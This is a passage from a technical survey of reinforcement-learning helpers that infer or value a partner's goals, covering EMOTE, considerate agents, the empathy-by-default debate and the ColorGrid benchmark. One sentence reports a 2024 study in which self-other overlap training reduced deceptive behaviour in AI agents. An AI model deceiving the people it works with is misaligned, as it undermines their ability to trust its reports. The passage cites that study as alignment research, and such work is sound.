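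*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested Empathic DQN on a harder problem. A person is stuck in a large vat, and the helper can smash the vat on the way to its own goal. The helper earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 per step. Any agent that steps into a vat stays there until the episode ends, so the helper can learn from experience how bad that is. Empathic DQN usually rescued the person if the vat was close to the helper's shortest path, but it did poorly when the rescue required a detour.

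The update rule may explain this. It includes the leader's position only one step ahead, and after that only the helper's selfish value. Smashing the vat improves the leader's position immediately, but the first step of a detour doesn't change it, so only what the helper loses by taking that step counts.

As an alternative, Tong and colleagues have the helper evaluate the person's position using several value functions learned from random rewards instead of from its own task. This weakens the assumption that the two agents want the same thing, since being stuck in a vat is bad for almost any goal that requires moving. Near the end of training, their helper rescued the person at least 99.5% of the time in all four layouts that had someone to rescue.

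### Adding the leader's return to the helper's reward

A helper can also consider the leader without assuming that the leader is similar to it, if it has another source of information about what the leader gains. In *Be Considerate* (2022), Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues gave the helper this information. The helper acts first, and others use the environment afterwards. The helper receives a list of value functions that the others might have, with a probability for each. When it finishes, it gets a bonus equal to the others' expected future return from the state it leaves behind, multiplied by a *caring coefficient*.

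The researchers compared this with a helper that considers only how well it could do the next agent's task itself. In one kitchen task, cooking with peanuts contaminates the room. Cleaning takes one extra step and disinfecting takes two, but the next cook has an allergy and can't start until someone disinfects. The helper that judged by its own abilities cleaned but didn't disinfect, so the next cook couldn't make a meal. The helper that knew about the allergy disinfected. In another task, a tall helper that judged by its own reach put the salt on the top shelf, so the shorter cook needed an extra step.

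In a workshop where two agents build boxes one after the other, a small caring coefficient made the first agent return a key that the second needed, with little loss of reward. But with a large coefficient, the first agent carried extra materials for the second, and the agents' average reward fell.

*Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, George Karimpanal and colleagues, 2022) gives the helper less information. The helper sees the leader's states and actions but has to infer the leader's rewards by inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes that the leader follows a fixed policy and that both agents' rewards depend on the same features, such as eating a pellet or opening a door. The algorithm rescales the inferred rewards to the same total size as the helper's own and trains the helper on a mixture of the two.

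The weights of the mixture change from moment to moment, giving more weight to the reward of whichever agent an action leaves much worse off than the other. In a small version of the video game Pac-Man, with Pac-Man as the helper and a ghost as the leader, the weight on Pac-Man's own reward averaged 0.27 for actions that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for actions that got Pac-Man killed.

The inferred rewards were less reliable. In two grid worlds, only the helper could open a door that blocked the leader's way to pellets. When the leader was behind the door, the algorithm inferred a reward of 10.8 for opening it and only 1.2 for eating a pellet. When just one of the leader's pellets was behind the door, it inferred −2.3 for opening the door and 3.2 for eating a pellet. The leader wanted pellets in both layouts, but many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and the algorithm inferred a different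 one in each layout.

### EMOTE: the same values with different objects

The same group tried to fix this by going back to the helper's own values. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice watching another person enjoy liquorice. An observer who imagined eating the liquorice would wrongly expect the person to dislike it. But if the observer imagines that the liquorice is chocolate, the person's enjoyment makes sense.

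EMOTE assumes that the two agents are *analogous*, which means that for every feature one agent values, the other values some feature to a similar degree. The features can differ, so the helper might collect red pellets and the leader green ones.

The helper observes the leader's states and actions. A neural network called the Imagination Network takes the leader's state and produces an altered version of it. A copy of the helper's own Q-network then evaluates the altered state. Training adjusts only the Imagination Network, and its loss has two parts:

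(1 − δ) × (error in predicting the leader's action) + δ × (difference between the original state and the altered one)

The program makes the prediction by applying the Boltzmann rule, with a rationality parameter of 1, to the helper's action values. The first part of the loss therefore favours an altered state in which the helper would do what the leader did, and the second part favours changing as little as possible. If the leader walks toward a green pellet, turning that pellet red explains the step. The program then uses the helper's action values in the altered state as the leader's action values in the real state.

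The leader's reward follows by rearranging the equation for action values:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ max Q(s′,a′)

If stepping onto the green pellet has an estimated value of 14.5, the best action afterwards is worth 5, and γ = 0.9, then the pellet's reward is 14.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 10. Any set of action values gives exactly one reward function this way. EMOTE takes the action values, and therefore the scale of the rewards, from the helper, so it doesn't have to choose among many possible reward functions as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does.

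The single answer comes from the analogy, not from more evidence about the leader. It also depends on which altered state the network finds, since many altered states would lead to the same predicted action. Senadeera and colleagues tested one version that alters each cell separately and another that alters the whole image. In the door tasks, both versions assigned a positive reward to the leader's pellets, but the size of that reward varied.

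In the first experiment, the helper shared a small grid world with two leaders. Each agent had pellets of its own colour, but the helper could step on anyone's. It trained on a weighted sum of its own reward and the leaders' inferred rewards. The researchers measured how often it collected all its pellets and how many of the leaders' pellets it took. They compared it with three existing inverse reinforcement learning methods and a reference version in which the programmers supplied the correct change of colours.

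| Method | Helper's win rate | Pellets taken from leader 1 | Pellets taken from leader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish helper | 0.95 | 2.38 | 1.66 |
| EMOTE, cell by cell | 0.93 | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| EMOTE, whole image | 0.93 | 1.75 | 1.08 |
| Cascaded supervised | 0.87 | 1.87 | 1.33 |
| Structured classification | 0.96 | 2.29 | 1.72 |
| Relative entropy | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.26 |
| Correct colours supplied | 0.91 | 1.75 | 1.08 |

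The whole-image version took as few pellets as the reference version, but its lead over the relative-entropy method was less than 0.2 pellets per leader, which is within the reported margins of about 0.3. The evidence is stronger for better inferred rewards than for better behaviour. EMOTE gave each leader's own pellets a clearly positive reward, which the structured-classification and relative-entropy methods did not do consistently.

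The second experiment reused the two door tasks, in which a button opens the door. When the leader was behind the door, the cell-by-cell version opened it in 99% of games, the same as the 2022 sympathy method, and the whole-image version in 83%. When only a pellet was behind it, the cell-by-cell version opened it in 40% of games and the whole-image version in 38%, compared with 17% for the sympathy method and 9% for a selfish helper.

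The reference version opened that second door in only 19% of games, so a correct analogy does not explain EMOTE's advantage. In the altered states, the Imagination Network sometimes turned the button into one of the helper's own pellets, because the leader walked toward the door behind it much as the helper walks toward a pellet. The helper may instead have opened the door because it mistook the button for something the leader wanted.

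EMOTE also reduced harm when the two agents were opponents. In one game, the helper could earn reward by harming the leader. It did so in 24% of games with the cell-by-cell version and 17% with the whole-image version, compared with 45% for the sympathy method and 50% for a selfish helper. In another game, where the leader wanted only to harm the helper, the helper's win rate fell from 73% when it was selfish to 44% and 47% with the two versions of EMOTE.

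### When the leader wants something different

In the earlier example of the room with two doors, the helper has its own goal behind the upper door, while the leader wants to reach the lower one. A helper that imagines itself in the leader's place uses its own values to estimate the leader's, so it concludes that the leader is better off near the upper door. Watching the leader doesn't correct this mistake, because the calculation doesn't use the leader's steps. Bussmann and colleagues recognized the problem and contrasted the golden rule, treating others as you would want to be treated, with the "platinum rule" of treating them as they want to be treated. For example, a robot may get reward for plugging itself into a wall, but a cat does not. They suggested combining their method with inverse reinforcement learning, or letting the other agent signal when it has come to harm.

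EMOTE can handle the two doors because its Imagination Network can move the helper's goal to the lower door when the leader steps down. But it can't represent a goal that has no counterpart among the helper's own. Senadeera and colleagues give the example of a helper that collects items and a leader that explores, and they add that a leader with more complex goals than the helper's will look simpler than it is. As δ approaches 1, the network leaves the state unchanged, and the method again assumes that the leader wants exactly what the helper wants. In practice, high values of δ worked best.

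EMOTE may also misjudge how strongly the leader prefers something, because it takes the scale of rewards from the helper. If the leader's pellets are worth 20 to the leader and the helper's are worth 10 to the helper, EMOTE may still infer a reward of about 10 for the leader.

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what the other agents do, without seeing their rewards. In a game called Clean Up, five agents eat apples worth 1 each, but apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. In one version, apples were worth 2 to two of the five agents. Agents that judged the others by their own values still shared the rewards more evenly than agents that could see everyone's true rewards. With self-based judgments, the poorest agent earned 101 under one rule for weighing the others'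 interests and 224 under another, compared with 1 and 117 when agents saw the true rewards.

This doesn't show that misjudging other agents is harmless. The two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the rest under every method, even when the other agents could see that they valued apples more. Since the other agents didn't act on this information, lacking it did no harm here. Mohamed and colleagues say that a real test would need agents that respond to the difference when they can see it.

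Even when everyone has the same reward function, a helper can project only the values it has learned, and sparse rewards make those hard to learn. In another of their games, five agents must leave a room. Pulling a lever reduces an agent's reward by 1, and if at least three agents pull at once, every agent at the door earns 10. Ordinary PPO agents never learned to pull. Some agents that judged the others by their own rewards reached the best possible total of 17. But an agent that never gets through the door doesn't learn that leaving is rewarded, so it can't use its reward model to interpret the others' behaviour. Mohamed and colleagues found that agents that added their estimate of the others' rewards to their own also needed a learned value function, which distinguishes good positions from bad ones before anyone earns a reward.

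### Preferences in an agent's activations

A helper may pick up information about a person's preferences while learning its own task, even if nobody designs it to. Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, looked for this information in the activations of a trained network, the numbers its internal units produce for a given input.

The agent acts in a grid world where it can press a button to collect apples. If it takes too many, a simulated human becomes angry and starts taking them back. A second button switches on an electric fence, which reduces the agent's reward at every step but scares the human away. The best strategy is to switch on the fence just before the human gets angry, so the agent has to keep track of the human's mood.

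Wichers trained a classifier on 50 labelled examples to predict whether the human's preferences were satisfied, meaning that the human was neither angry nor scared away by the fence. The measure of success was AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a satisfied case a higher score than an unsatisfied one, so guessing scores 0.5. A classifier that used the activations of the agent's last hidden layer scored 0.93, and one that used the raw image of the grid world scored 0.80. The best single activation scored 0.88.

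In a control experiment where the agent lost nothing if the human took its apples, its activations scored only 0.79, about the same as the image. The original network therefore seems to have learned about the human's mood because the mood affected its reward, not just because any trained network produces useful features.

This result is evidence that an agent's own training can make a preference easier to find with few labels. The classifier predicted a single yes-or-no fact that the designer had chosen and labelled, so the result is not evidence that the agent inferred what the human wanted in general. The agent used what it had learned to time an electric fence, not to act on the human's behalf. Wichers proposed using the classifier as a new reward function but left that to future work, so it is unknown whether an agent trained on it would help the human.

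### The dispute over empathy by default

Wichers's agent represented the human's anger without caring about it. Some researchers think caring could come from the same kind of learning. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Steven Byrnes quotes Beren Millidge's 2023 version of this argument. The brain can't experience the reward of every possible situation, so it learns a *reward model* that predicts reward from its internal representation of the world. An efficient representation will use much of the same code for "I am eating" and "someone else is eating", so a reward model that generalizes smoothly will assign some reward to the second situation too. Millidge concludes that basic empathy is a natural result of this design and did not have to evolve separately, although evolution may have strengthened or suppressed it.

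Byrnes replies that learning would quickly remove the overlap. Tofu and feta look alike, but adults who like one don't therefore like the other, because the two taste different and the reward model learns to separate them. The model would likewise learn to separate eating tofu from watching a friend, Ahmed, eat it. Each time Ahmed eats, the observer tastes nothing and stays hungry, so the model lowers the reward it predicts. If that prediction starts at 0.8 and each meal corrects a tenth of the error, it falls below 0.1 after 20 meals.

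Byrnes concedes that the spillover may exist briefly, for example in early childhood, and that the shared representation of tofu persists after the shared reward is gone. He also accepts that a specific evolved mechanism could protect empathy from correction, but then that mechanism, rather than the general design, would explain empathy.

The reply is convincing for an agent that keeps updating its reward model on everything it sees, but less so for one that stops updating the model or rarely encounters the cases that would correct it. The methods above are designed to avoid this correction. Empathic DQN trains Q only on the robot's real experiences, not on the swapped states, and Mohamed and colleagues' agents fit their reward models only to their own experience. The designers also wrote the leader's estimated value into the training by hand, so the success of these agents isn't evidence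 that empathy arises by default.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), by Yoshida and Man, describes experiments in which one agent has access to food and can eat it or pass it to a partner, who has none. Each agent's reward depends on keeping its own energy at a healthy level. When the first agent could see its partner's energy but its reward didn't depend on it, the agent rarely shared. It learned to share when the researchers added half of the partner's deficit to its own.

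In a later version, both agents expressed their energy in the same way. The agent saw only its partner's outward expression and learned to read it by practising on its own expression. In a grid world, the pair survived for about 350 steps when the agent only observed its partner, and for more than 2,600 when it also shared the partner's deficit. These results fit Byrnes's view that information about another's needs does not produce care by itself. They don't test Millidge's mechanism directly, because the reward came from a fixed formula and not from a learned model that could generalise from the agent to its partner.

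*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) likewise uses separate parts of its design to predict a partner's actions and to value the partner's outcomes. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) trains for overlap by penalizing differences between a network's activations for itself and for others, rather than relying on overlap to arise by default. The training reduced deceptive behaviour, though the size of the reduction varied by scenario.

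## Helpers trained to watch a partner in small grid worlds

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a model of how the leader chooses, and empathic methods need the leader's values to resemble the helper's. Two early experiments, from 2019 and 2021, made neither assumption, and the helper learned to interpret the leader's movements from reward.

### Collecting the right objects together

*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) puts a leader and a helper in a 5 × 5 grid with ten objects of two classes, such as lemons and plums. One class is the target, and only the leader knows which. An agent collects an object by entering its cell, and both agents then receive +1 if the object is in the target class and −1 if it is not. Each episode lasts ten steps.

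The helper's input doesn't include these rewards, so it can't learn the target class by picking up an object. If it assigns probability p to a class being the target, its expected reward for collecting an object of that class is 2p − 1. This is zero when both classes are equally likely, so the helper should watch the leader before collecting anything.

The helper's memory comes from a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. Training changes the network's weights over many thousands of episodes, but within an episode only the internal state changes. If the leader walks past a plum to reach a lemon at step 2, the network can still use that observation at step 6. The program clears the state before each new episode.

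During training, a second network stands in for a person and plays the leader. Both networks learn at the same time by Q-learning, so the leader can learn to make its goal obvious while the helper learns to recognize it. The method assumes that people will behave much like this second network. Woodward and colleagues measured success by the joint reward on 100 new tasks, averaged over ten trained pairs, and recorded how much each agent contributed.

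| Setting | Players | Joint reward | Leader's share | Helper's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full view, free movement | Helper told the target | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| | Helper with memory | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| | Helper without memory | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| | Leader alone | 4.0 | 4.0 | – |
| Full view, leader's moves cost 0.4 | Helper told the target | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| | Helper with memory | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
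| | Helper without memory | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| | Leader alone | 1.2 | 1.2 | – |
| Narrow view | Helper with memory | 4.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Single object in a corridor | Helper with memory | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Camera images | Trained leader and helper | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| | Person and helper | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| | Trained leader alone | 3.9 | 3.9 | – |
| | Person alone | 3.8 | 3.8 | – |

When movement carried no penalty, the helper with memory produced about two-thirds of the improvement that a helper would have produced if it had been told the target. The helper without memory moved on 80% of steps but never collected an object.

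When both agents received a penalty of 0.4 each time the leader moved, the leader moved little and the helper collected nearly everything. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point out that actions in an assistance game both earn reward and signal what the human wants. The penalty makes moving a poor way for the leader to earn reward, but a single move can still be worth the penalty as a signal. In one episode the leader didn't move at all, and the helper inferred the target from that. With only two classes, staying still can be as informative as moving if both agents have learned the same convention.

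In the narrow-view setting, each agent saw only the cells within one step, and all the objects lay around the edge of the grid. The helper learned to walk with the leader until a move revealed the target, then leave to collect objects on its own.

In the corridor setting, the helper learned to do something like ask a question. It knew in half the episodes whether the single object was worth collecting, but the leader couldn't tell which episodes those were. When the helper didn't know, it stepped into the leader's view. The leader walked until it saw the object, then took one more step toward it only if it was worth collecting. However, there were only eight possible tasks, all of which appeared in training, and the leader didn't respond when the helper stepped into view late in an episode. The pair had learned a routine for this corridor rather than a general ability to ask questions.

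### When a person takes the leader's place

In the camera-image setting, Woodward and colleagues recruited ten people, who each played 20 games with a trained helper and 20 without. The helper raised their average score from 3.8 to 4.2. In 12% of games, it collected only the wrong fruit. In the other games, the joint reward averaged 4.7, about the same as a trained leader and helper earned together.

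These figures imply a joint reward of about 0.5 in games where the helper guessed the wrong fruit, though rounding makes this imprecise. Compared with playing alone, people gained about 0.9 from a correct guess and lost about 3.3 from a wrong one. At those rates, a helper that guesses wrong in more than about a fifth of games does more harm than good.

Woodward and colleagues attributed the errors to *co-adaptation*, in which two agents that learn together develop habits that outsiders don't share. In the narrow-view setting, for instance, each pair tended to start every episode by moving in the same direction, but that direction differed between training runs. They suggested training each helper with many different leaders. *Behaviour-conditioned policies for cooperative reinforcement learning tasks* (2021) tried a similar remedy for partners whose skill, rather than goal, was unknown, and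 found that practice with a generated population of partners helped an agent adapt to new ones.

Training was also unreliable. With separate Q-networks, each agent has to predict rewards that depend partly on the other's actions, which it can't see. For the camera images, Woodward and colleagues gave the two agents a shared value function during training, so each agent's network only had to estimate the advantage of its own actions. Even then, 64% of training runs collapsed, compared with 75% for the original design.

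### Opening a shortcut after watching

In *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2021), the helper finishes watching before it acts. The environment is a 7 × 7 grid with four goals and an L-shaped wall, all placed at random. There are four kinds of leader, each trained with PPO to take the shortest route to a different goal. The helper watches one leader take the first four steps of four unassisted episodes, each in a different layout. It then sees the same leader at the start of a new layout and makes a single decision about whether to open a shortcut through the wall.

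The leader loses 1 for every step and gains 1 for reaching its goal. The helper trains on the same reward, minus 1 if it opens the wall, so opening the wall is worthwhile only if it saves the leader more than one step on average. Suppose one of the four goals is behind the wall and the shortcut would save three steps to reach it. The helper should open the wall if it knows that this is the leader's goal, but not if all four goals are equally likely, because the expected saving is then only 0.75 steps.

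The network represents the leader with two numbers, called the *behaviour embedding*, which it computes from the observed paths. Convolutional layers process each frame, which shows the leader, the wall and the four goals. The network averages the results over the steps of each episode, passes them through another layer and averages again over the four episodes. A final layer then produces the embedding. A separate part of the network, the *policy head*, takes the embedding and the new layout and gives a probability of opening the wall. Averaging over the steps discards their order, so the network has to rely on where the leader tends to be in relation to the goals.

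Keurulainen and colleagues trained the embedding in three ways. In end-to-end training, the only training signal was the reward for opening or not opening the wall. In the other two versions, they first trained the embedding to predict either the leader's next action or the leader's goal. The goal version needs correct labels, but the action version needs only recordings of behaviour. They measured success by the average return, including the penalty for opening the wall.

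| Helper | Average return |
|---|---|
| Never opens the wall | −5.85 |
| Always opens the wall | −5.19 |
| Sees only the new layout | −4.82 |
| Watches the leader, end-to-end training | −4.66 |
| Watches the leader, first trained to predict actions | −4.59 |
| Watches the leader, first trained to predict goals | −4.59 |
| Told the true goal | −4.48 |
| Best possible decision | −4.47 |

A helper that saw only the layout, without knowing the leader's goal, achieved about three-quarters of the possible gain over never opening the wall. It could open the wall when every goal was on the far side and leave it closed when none was. Watching the leader closed about half of the remaining gap to a helper told the true goal, or about two-thirds if the helper had first been trained to predict either actions or goals. Predicting actions worked as well as predicting goals, which is encouraging because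 recordings of people are seldom labeled with their goals.

The embeddings in the end-to-end version formed a separate cluster for each goal, even without goal labels. Keurulainen and colleagues compare this with inverse reinforcement learning, but the helper only had to distinguish four familiar kinds of leader. The method gives no reason to expect a sensible embedding for a leader that wants a fifth goal or wants to avoid one of the four.

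### Watching an expert for one's own benefit

An agent can also learn from another's behaviour without trying to help it. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed a learner in a 13 × 13 grid world called Goal Cycle with two experts. Each agent earns its own reward by visiting three identical-looking tiles in a hidden order. The first tile it visits always earns 1. After that, a correct tile earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1.5. The tiles move between episodes, so an agent has to find the order again each time, by guessing or by watching an expert.

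With three tiles, there are two possible orders, so a blind guess at the second tile earns an average reward of (1 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25. Guessing can still increase the total reward over an episode because it reveals the order, but only if the agent has already learned to use that information. In every run, agents that trained alone learned to stop after the first tile. Agents that trained with plain PPO beside the experts did the same, although they could see the experts visiting the tiles correctly.

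Ndousse and colleagues explain the difficulty with an expert that uses a key to open a door. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, change the policy in the direction

Σ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) Rₜ

where Rₜ is the learner's total discounted reward after step t. If the learner watches the expert open the door but earns nothing in that episode, every term is zero, and the observation has no effect on the policy. Q-learning has a similar problem. Once all its estimates have fallen to zero, the network can make correct predictions without representing the door at all. The argument doesn't apply exactly to Goal Cycle, where the first tile always gives a reward, and the penalties there also discourage exploration.

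The remedy was an auxiliary prediction loss. Extra layers predict the learner's next view from its current view and action, and the loss is the average difference between the predicted and actual images. When an expert does something unexpected, the prediction error gives the network something to learn from even if the learner earns no reward. To reduce the error, the network has to anticipate where the experts will go, but the loss doesn't require the learner to copy them.

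With this loss, most of the five training runs produced learners that outperformed the experts, while the others failed to learn. The successful learners waited while an expert took the penalties for finding the order, and then followed the expert. A loss for reconstructing the current view also helped, but less. When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty for wrong tiles, agents did not come to rely on the experts, since they could then guess without penalty.

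Learners that depended on experts could follow new ones through an unfamiliar maze, but they did worse when left alone. Mixing solo episodes into the training corrected this. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) used a three-dimensional version of the task in which the expert came and went at random during training. The agents learned to remember the order after the expert left. Their score fell to zero when the researchers removed the agent's memory, the expert, or a loss for predicting the expert's position.

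The benefit doesn't carry over to every environment. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) tested a similar loss in a game based on Minecraft. Agents completed an average of 15.4 achievements when they couldn't see the expert, 14.4 when they could, and 15.4 when they could see it and were trained with the loss. Ye and colleagues suggest the agents were too rarely within sight of each other. The expert also averaged only 15.8, so there was little to gain from watching it.

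Goal Cycle is easier than helping in one respect, because the learner and the experts have the same reward function. The learner can tell from its own reward whether it was right to follow an expert, so it doesn't have to find out what the expert wants. It also doesn't help the expert.

### What made these tasks learnable

Both helpers chose among a few goals that they had met many times in training. A helper has to answer one yes-or-no question to choose between two classes of fruit, and two to choose among four goals. One well-chosen move can answer the fruit question. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) counts the fruit task among several early assistance games with about ten or fewer possible goals.

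The goals were also stable. Averaging over four episodes makes sense only if the leader wants the same thing in all of them, and a recurrent network can safely accumulate evidence only if the goal stays fixed, whereas in *ColorGrid* it changes partway through.

The simulated leaders also behaved consistently. Keurulainen and colleagues' helper met the same four kinds of leader throughout. Woodward and colleagues' helper made serious mistakes when humans took the place of the simulated leader it had trained with.

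Finally, the helpers trained on the true reward, which was easy to find. The fruit-collecting pair had ten objects on 25 cells, so they got frequent feedback even when they moved at random. The helper at the wall only had to choose between two options, so it could try both. Neither experiment therefore shows that a helper can learn from a leader when reward is sparse. Goal Cycle comes closer to showing this, but its agents were learning to earn reward for themselves.

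More recent work no longer needs the true reward. *MindZero* trains a language model to propose goals and rewards it when those goals make the leader's observed actions likely. In a grid world where the leader must bring two coloured blocks together, helpers trained this way sped up the task by 23.0% and 24.5%, depending on model size. Without this training, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave no speedup because their guesses kept changing and the helper kept changing direction. In a simulated household with 12 human participants, a helper trained with *MindZero* gave a 19.7% speedup. But the method needs a planner or another language model to judge how likely an action is under each goal, and this brings back an assumption about how the leader chooses.

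## ColorGrid: a helper that did not learn a changing hidden goal

In the fruit and wall experiments, the leader's goal stayed the same throughout. In *ColorGrid*, a benchmark from January 2025, the leader's goal changes at random while both agents are acting, and the helper is not told when it changes. Helpers trained with PPO did badly at this task, although a short hand-written rule did well.

The board has 32 × 32 cells. About 10% of them contain blocks, split roughly equally among three colours. An agent collects a block by moving into its cell. At any moment one colour is the goal. In the standard version, collecting a block of that colour gives a reward of 1, and collecting one of either other colour gives −1. Both agents receive the reward, whichever of them collected the block. A new block of the same colour then appears in a random empty cell.

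At each step, the program has a 1 in 32 chance of drawing a new goal colour. One draw in three picks the current colour again, so the goal changes with probability 2/3 × 1/32, or about 2.08% per step, and lasts 48 steps on average. The nearest block of any colour is usually within five steps, so the leader can collect several before the goal changes.

The helper sees the whole board, including the leader and the colour of every block. Like the fruit helper, it doesn't see the goal or the rewards, but its recurrent network lets it remember what the leader collected. It trains on the true shared reward. The method makes no explicit assumptions about how the leader chooses. The researchers measured success by the agents' total reward and also watched recordings of their behaviour, but they did not report how often the helper correctly inferred the goal colour.

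### Three reward settings

In the main experiment, the leader was a network that had already learned to collect the goal colour and no longer changed. It scored about as well as a leader that used A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. The researchers trained a new helper beside it under three reward settings, using plain PPO with no auxiliary prediction loss.

| Right block | Wrong block | Average for a random block | What the helper learned |
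|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −1 | +0.67 | Collect every block in its path |
| +2 | −1 | 0 | Often collect the right colour, with some mistakes |
| +1 | −1 | −0.33 | Avoid all blocks |

The goal kept changing, so the helper in the middle setting must have sometimes used the leader's behaviour to choose a colour. In the other two settings it ignored colour altogether.

The researchers attribute these results to the average reward for a random block. A calculation that is not in their paper suggests why the middle setting, R = 2, is special. If a right block earns R, a wrong block loses 1, and a block has probability p of being the right colour, collecting it earns pR − (1 − p) on average. This is positive only if p is greater than 1/(R + 1), which is 1/5 for R = 4, 1/3 for R = 2 and 1/2 for R = 1. A helper that has learned nothing from the leader gives each colour a probability of 1/3, so its expected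 reward for collecting a block is zero when R = 2.

Suppose the leader turns slightly toward a red block, which raises the probability of red to 40% and lowers blue and green to 30% each. With R = 2, a red block is now worth 0.2 on average and the others −0.1, so the helper should collect red and avoid the rest. With R = 4, all three probabilities are still above 1/5, so the helper should keep collecting any block in its path. It would need to be more than 60% sure of red before avoiding both other colours. With R = 1, even a red block is worth −0.2 on average, so the helper should still collect nothing.

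This matters because PPO improves a policy in small steps, and a network early in training can get only faint clues from the leader's movements. With R = 2, acting on a faint clue immediately earns more reward, so training reinforces this behaviour. With R = 1, a helper that acts on a faint clue loses 0.2 per block. That is better than the 0.33 it would lose by collecting at random but worse than collecting nothing, and avoiding blocks is much easier to learn than reading the leader. Once the helper avoids all blocks, its reward no longer depends on colour, so training can't teach it which colour is right.

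The calculation covers one block at a time. With R = 4, the same clue should make the helper choose a red block, worth 1.0, over an equally close blue one, worth 0.5. Weak evidence is therefore somewhat useful in that setting, but not useful enough to justify walking around a block.

The leader's choices also give the helper strong evidence in every setting. When a reliable leader collects a red block, the helper can be almost certain that red is the goal. Even without further evidence, the probability that red is still the goal is about 69% after 20 steps and doesn't fall below 50% until step 44. A helper that could already infer the goal from the leader's choices would do well in all three settings, but the helper has to learn to do this by trial and error.

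The researchers attribute the failure at R = 1 to sparse reward, because the helper seldom happens to collect a right block shortly after the leader does. That coincidence may be rare, but the helper still gets frequent feedback. A random step lands on a block about one time in ten, so the helper receives about a dozen rewards or penalties in 128 steps. The problem is that two-thirds of them are penalties.

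The researchers argue that real assistance is most like the R = 1 setting, because more actions are harmful than helpful. The helper that collects nothing is harmless but useless. The researchers add that even the helper in the middle setting makes too many mistakes for work where errors are serious.

### A hand-written rule did better

The researchers also wrote a helper by hand. It moves between empty cells until the leader collects a block, and after that takes the shortest path to the nearest block of the colour the leader collected last. This rule clearly outscored every trained helper.

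The rule's success shows that the helper did not fail for lack of information. The leader's actions reveal the goal well enough, and remembering a single colour is sufficient. The rule doesn't need to detect changes of goal, because after a change it pursues the wrong colour only until the leader next collects a block, usually a few steps later.

The comparison was not quite even. The hand-written helper followed the A* leader and the trained helpers followed the trained leader, though the two leaders scored about the same. The hand-written helper could also navigate from the start, while the trained helpers had to learn both to navigate and to interpret the leader.

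Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a changing goal need not be a serious obstacle. In their model, the human's preference can change every round. If the human signals each preference consistently, the assistant can still use a fixed rule that maps each human action to a response. They proved that an assistant can learn such a rule if the human follows a suitable algorithm that seldom changes its signals. The assistant's average shortfall, measured against 63% of the best joint reward, shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds.

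That guarantee requires that the sequence of preferences not depend on earlier play, and the random changes in *ColorGrid* meet this condition. But the assistant in that setting responds once per round, while a helper in *ColorGrid* has to make several moves before it earns any reward.

### Introducing the penalty gradually

*Penalty annealing* means training agents with little or no penalty for mistakes at first, then gradually raising it. Ndousse and colleagues used it in Goal Cycle to train agents that did well despite a large penalty. In *ColorGrid*, training lasts 80 million steps. With annealing, a wrong block carries no penalty for the first 4 million steps, and the penalty then rises steadily to its full size at 10 million.

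The researchers tested annealing and the auxiliary prediction loss at R = 1, with the goal colour visible to both agents. The scores are total rewards over 128 steps, averaged over three training runs.

| Auxiliary prediction loss | Penalty annealing | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 48.8 |
| No | Yes | 32.8 |
| Yes | No | −0.7 |
| No | No | −1.0 |

Without annealing, the agents learned to avoid blocks even though they were given the correct colour, so hiding the goal can't be the only reason helpers fail. An untrained network collects blocks without regard to the goal input, so about two-thirds of them are wrong, and it learns to stop collecting before it learns to use the input.

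The auxiliary loss adds −κ log ĉ to the PPO loss, where ĉ is the probability the network gives the correct colour and κ is usually 0.2. With κ = 0.2, this adds about 0.22 if the network gives each colour a probability of 1/3, and about 0.02 if it gives the correct colour 90%.

In this test the correct answer was already in the input, so the benefit is not evidence that the loss teaches a helper to infer a goal from the leader. The researchers attribute the benefit to the loss making the network's shared layers keep the goal colour available for choosing actions. On a sparser board, with blocks in only 5% of the cells, agents without the loss stopped collecting when the penalty began to rise, while agents with the loss recovered. Doubling κ to 0.4 made performance worse.

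The earlier calculation also suggests why annealing might help less when the goal is hidden. If a right block adds 1 to the reward and a wrong one subtracts c, collecting has a positive expected reward when p is greater than c/(1 + c). This threshold is 0 with no penalty, 1/5 at a quarter of the full penalty, 1/3 at half and 1/2 at the full penalty. So annealing takes the agents through the same thresholds as the R = 4 and R = 2 settings before they reach R = 1.

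On this schedule, collecting at random no longer yields a positive reward on average after 7 million steps. An agent that can see the goal colour may well have learned to use it by then. A helper that has to infer the colour from the leader's behaviour has a harder task, and it has little incentive to learn it early because collecting everything is still rewarded. Ndousse and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed the penalty in Goal Cycle.

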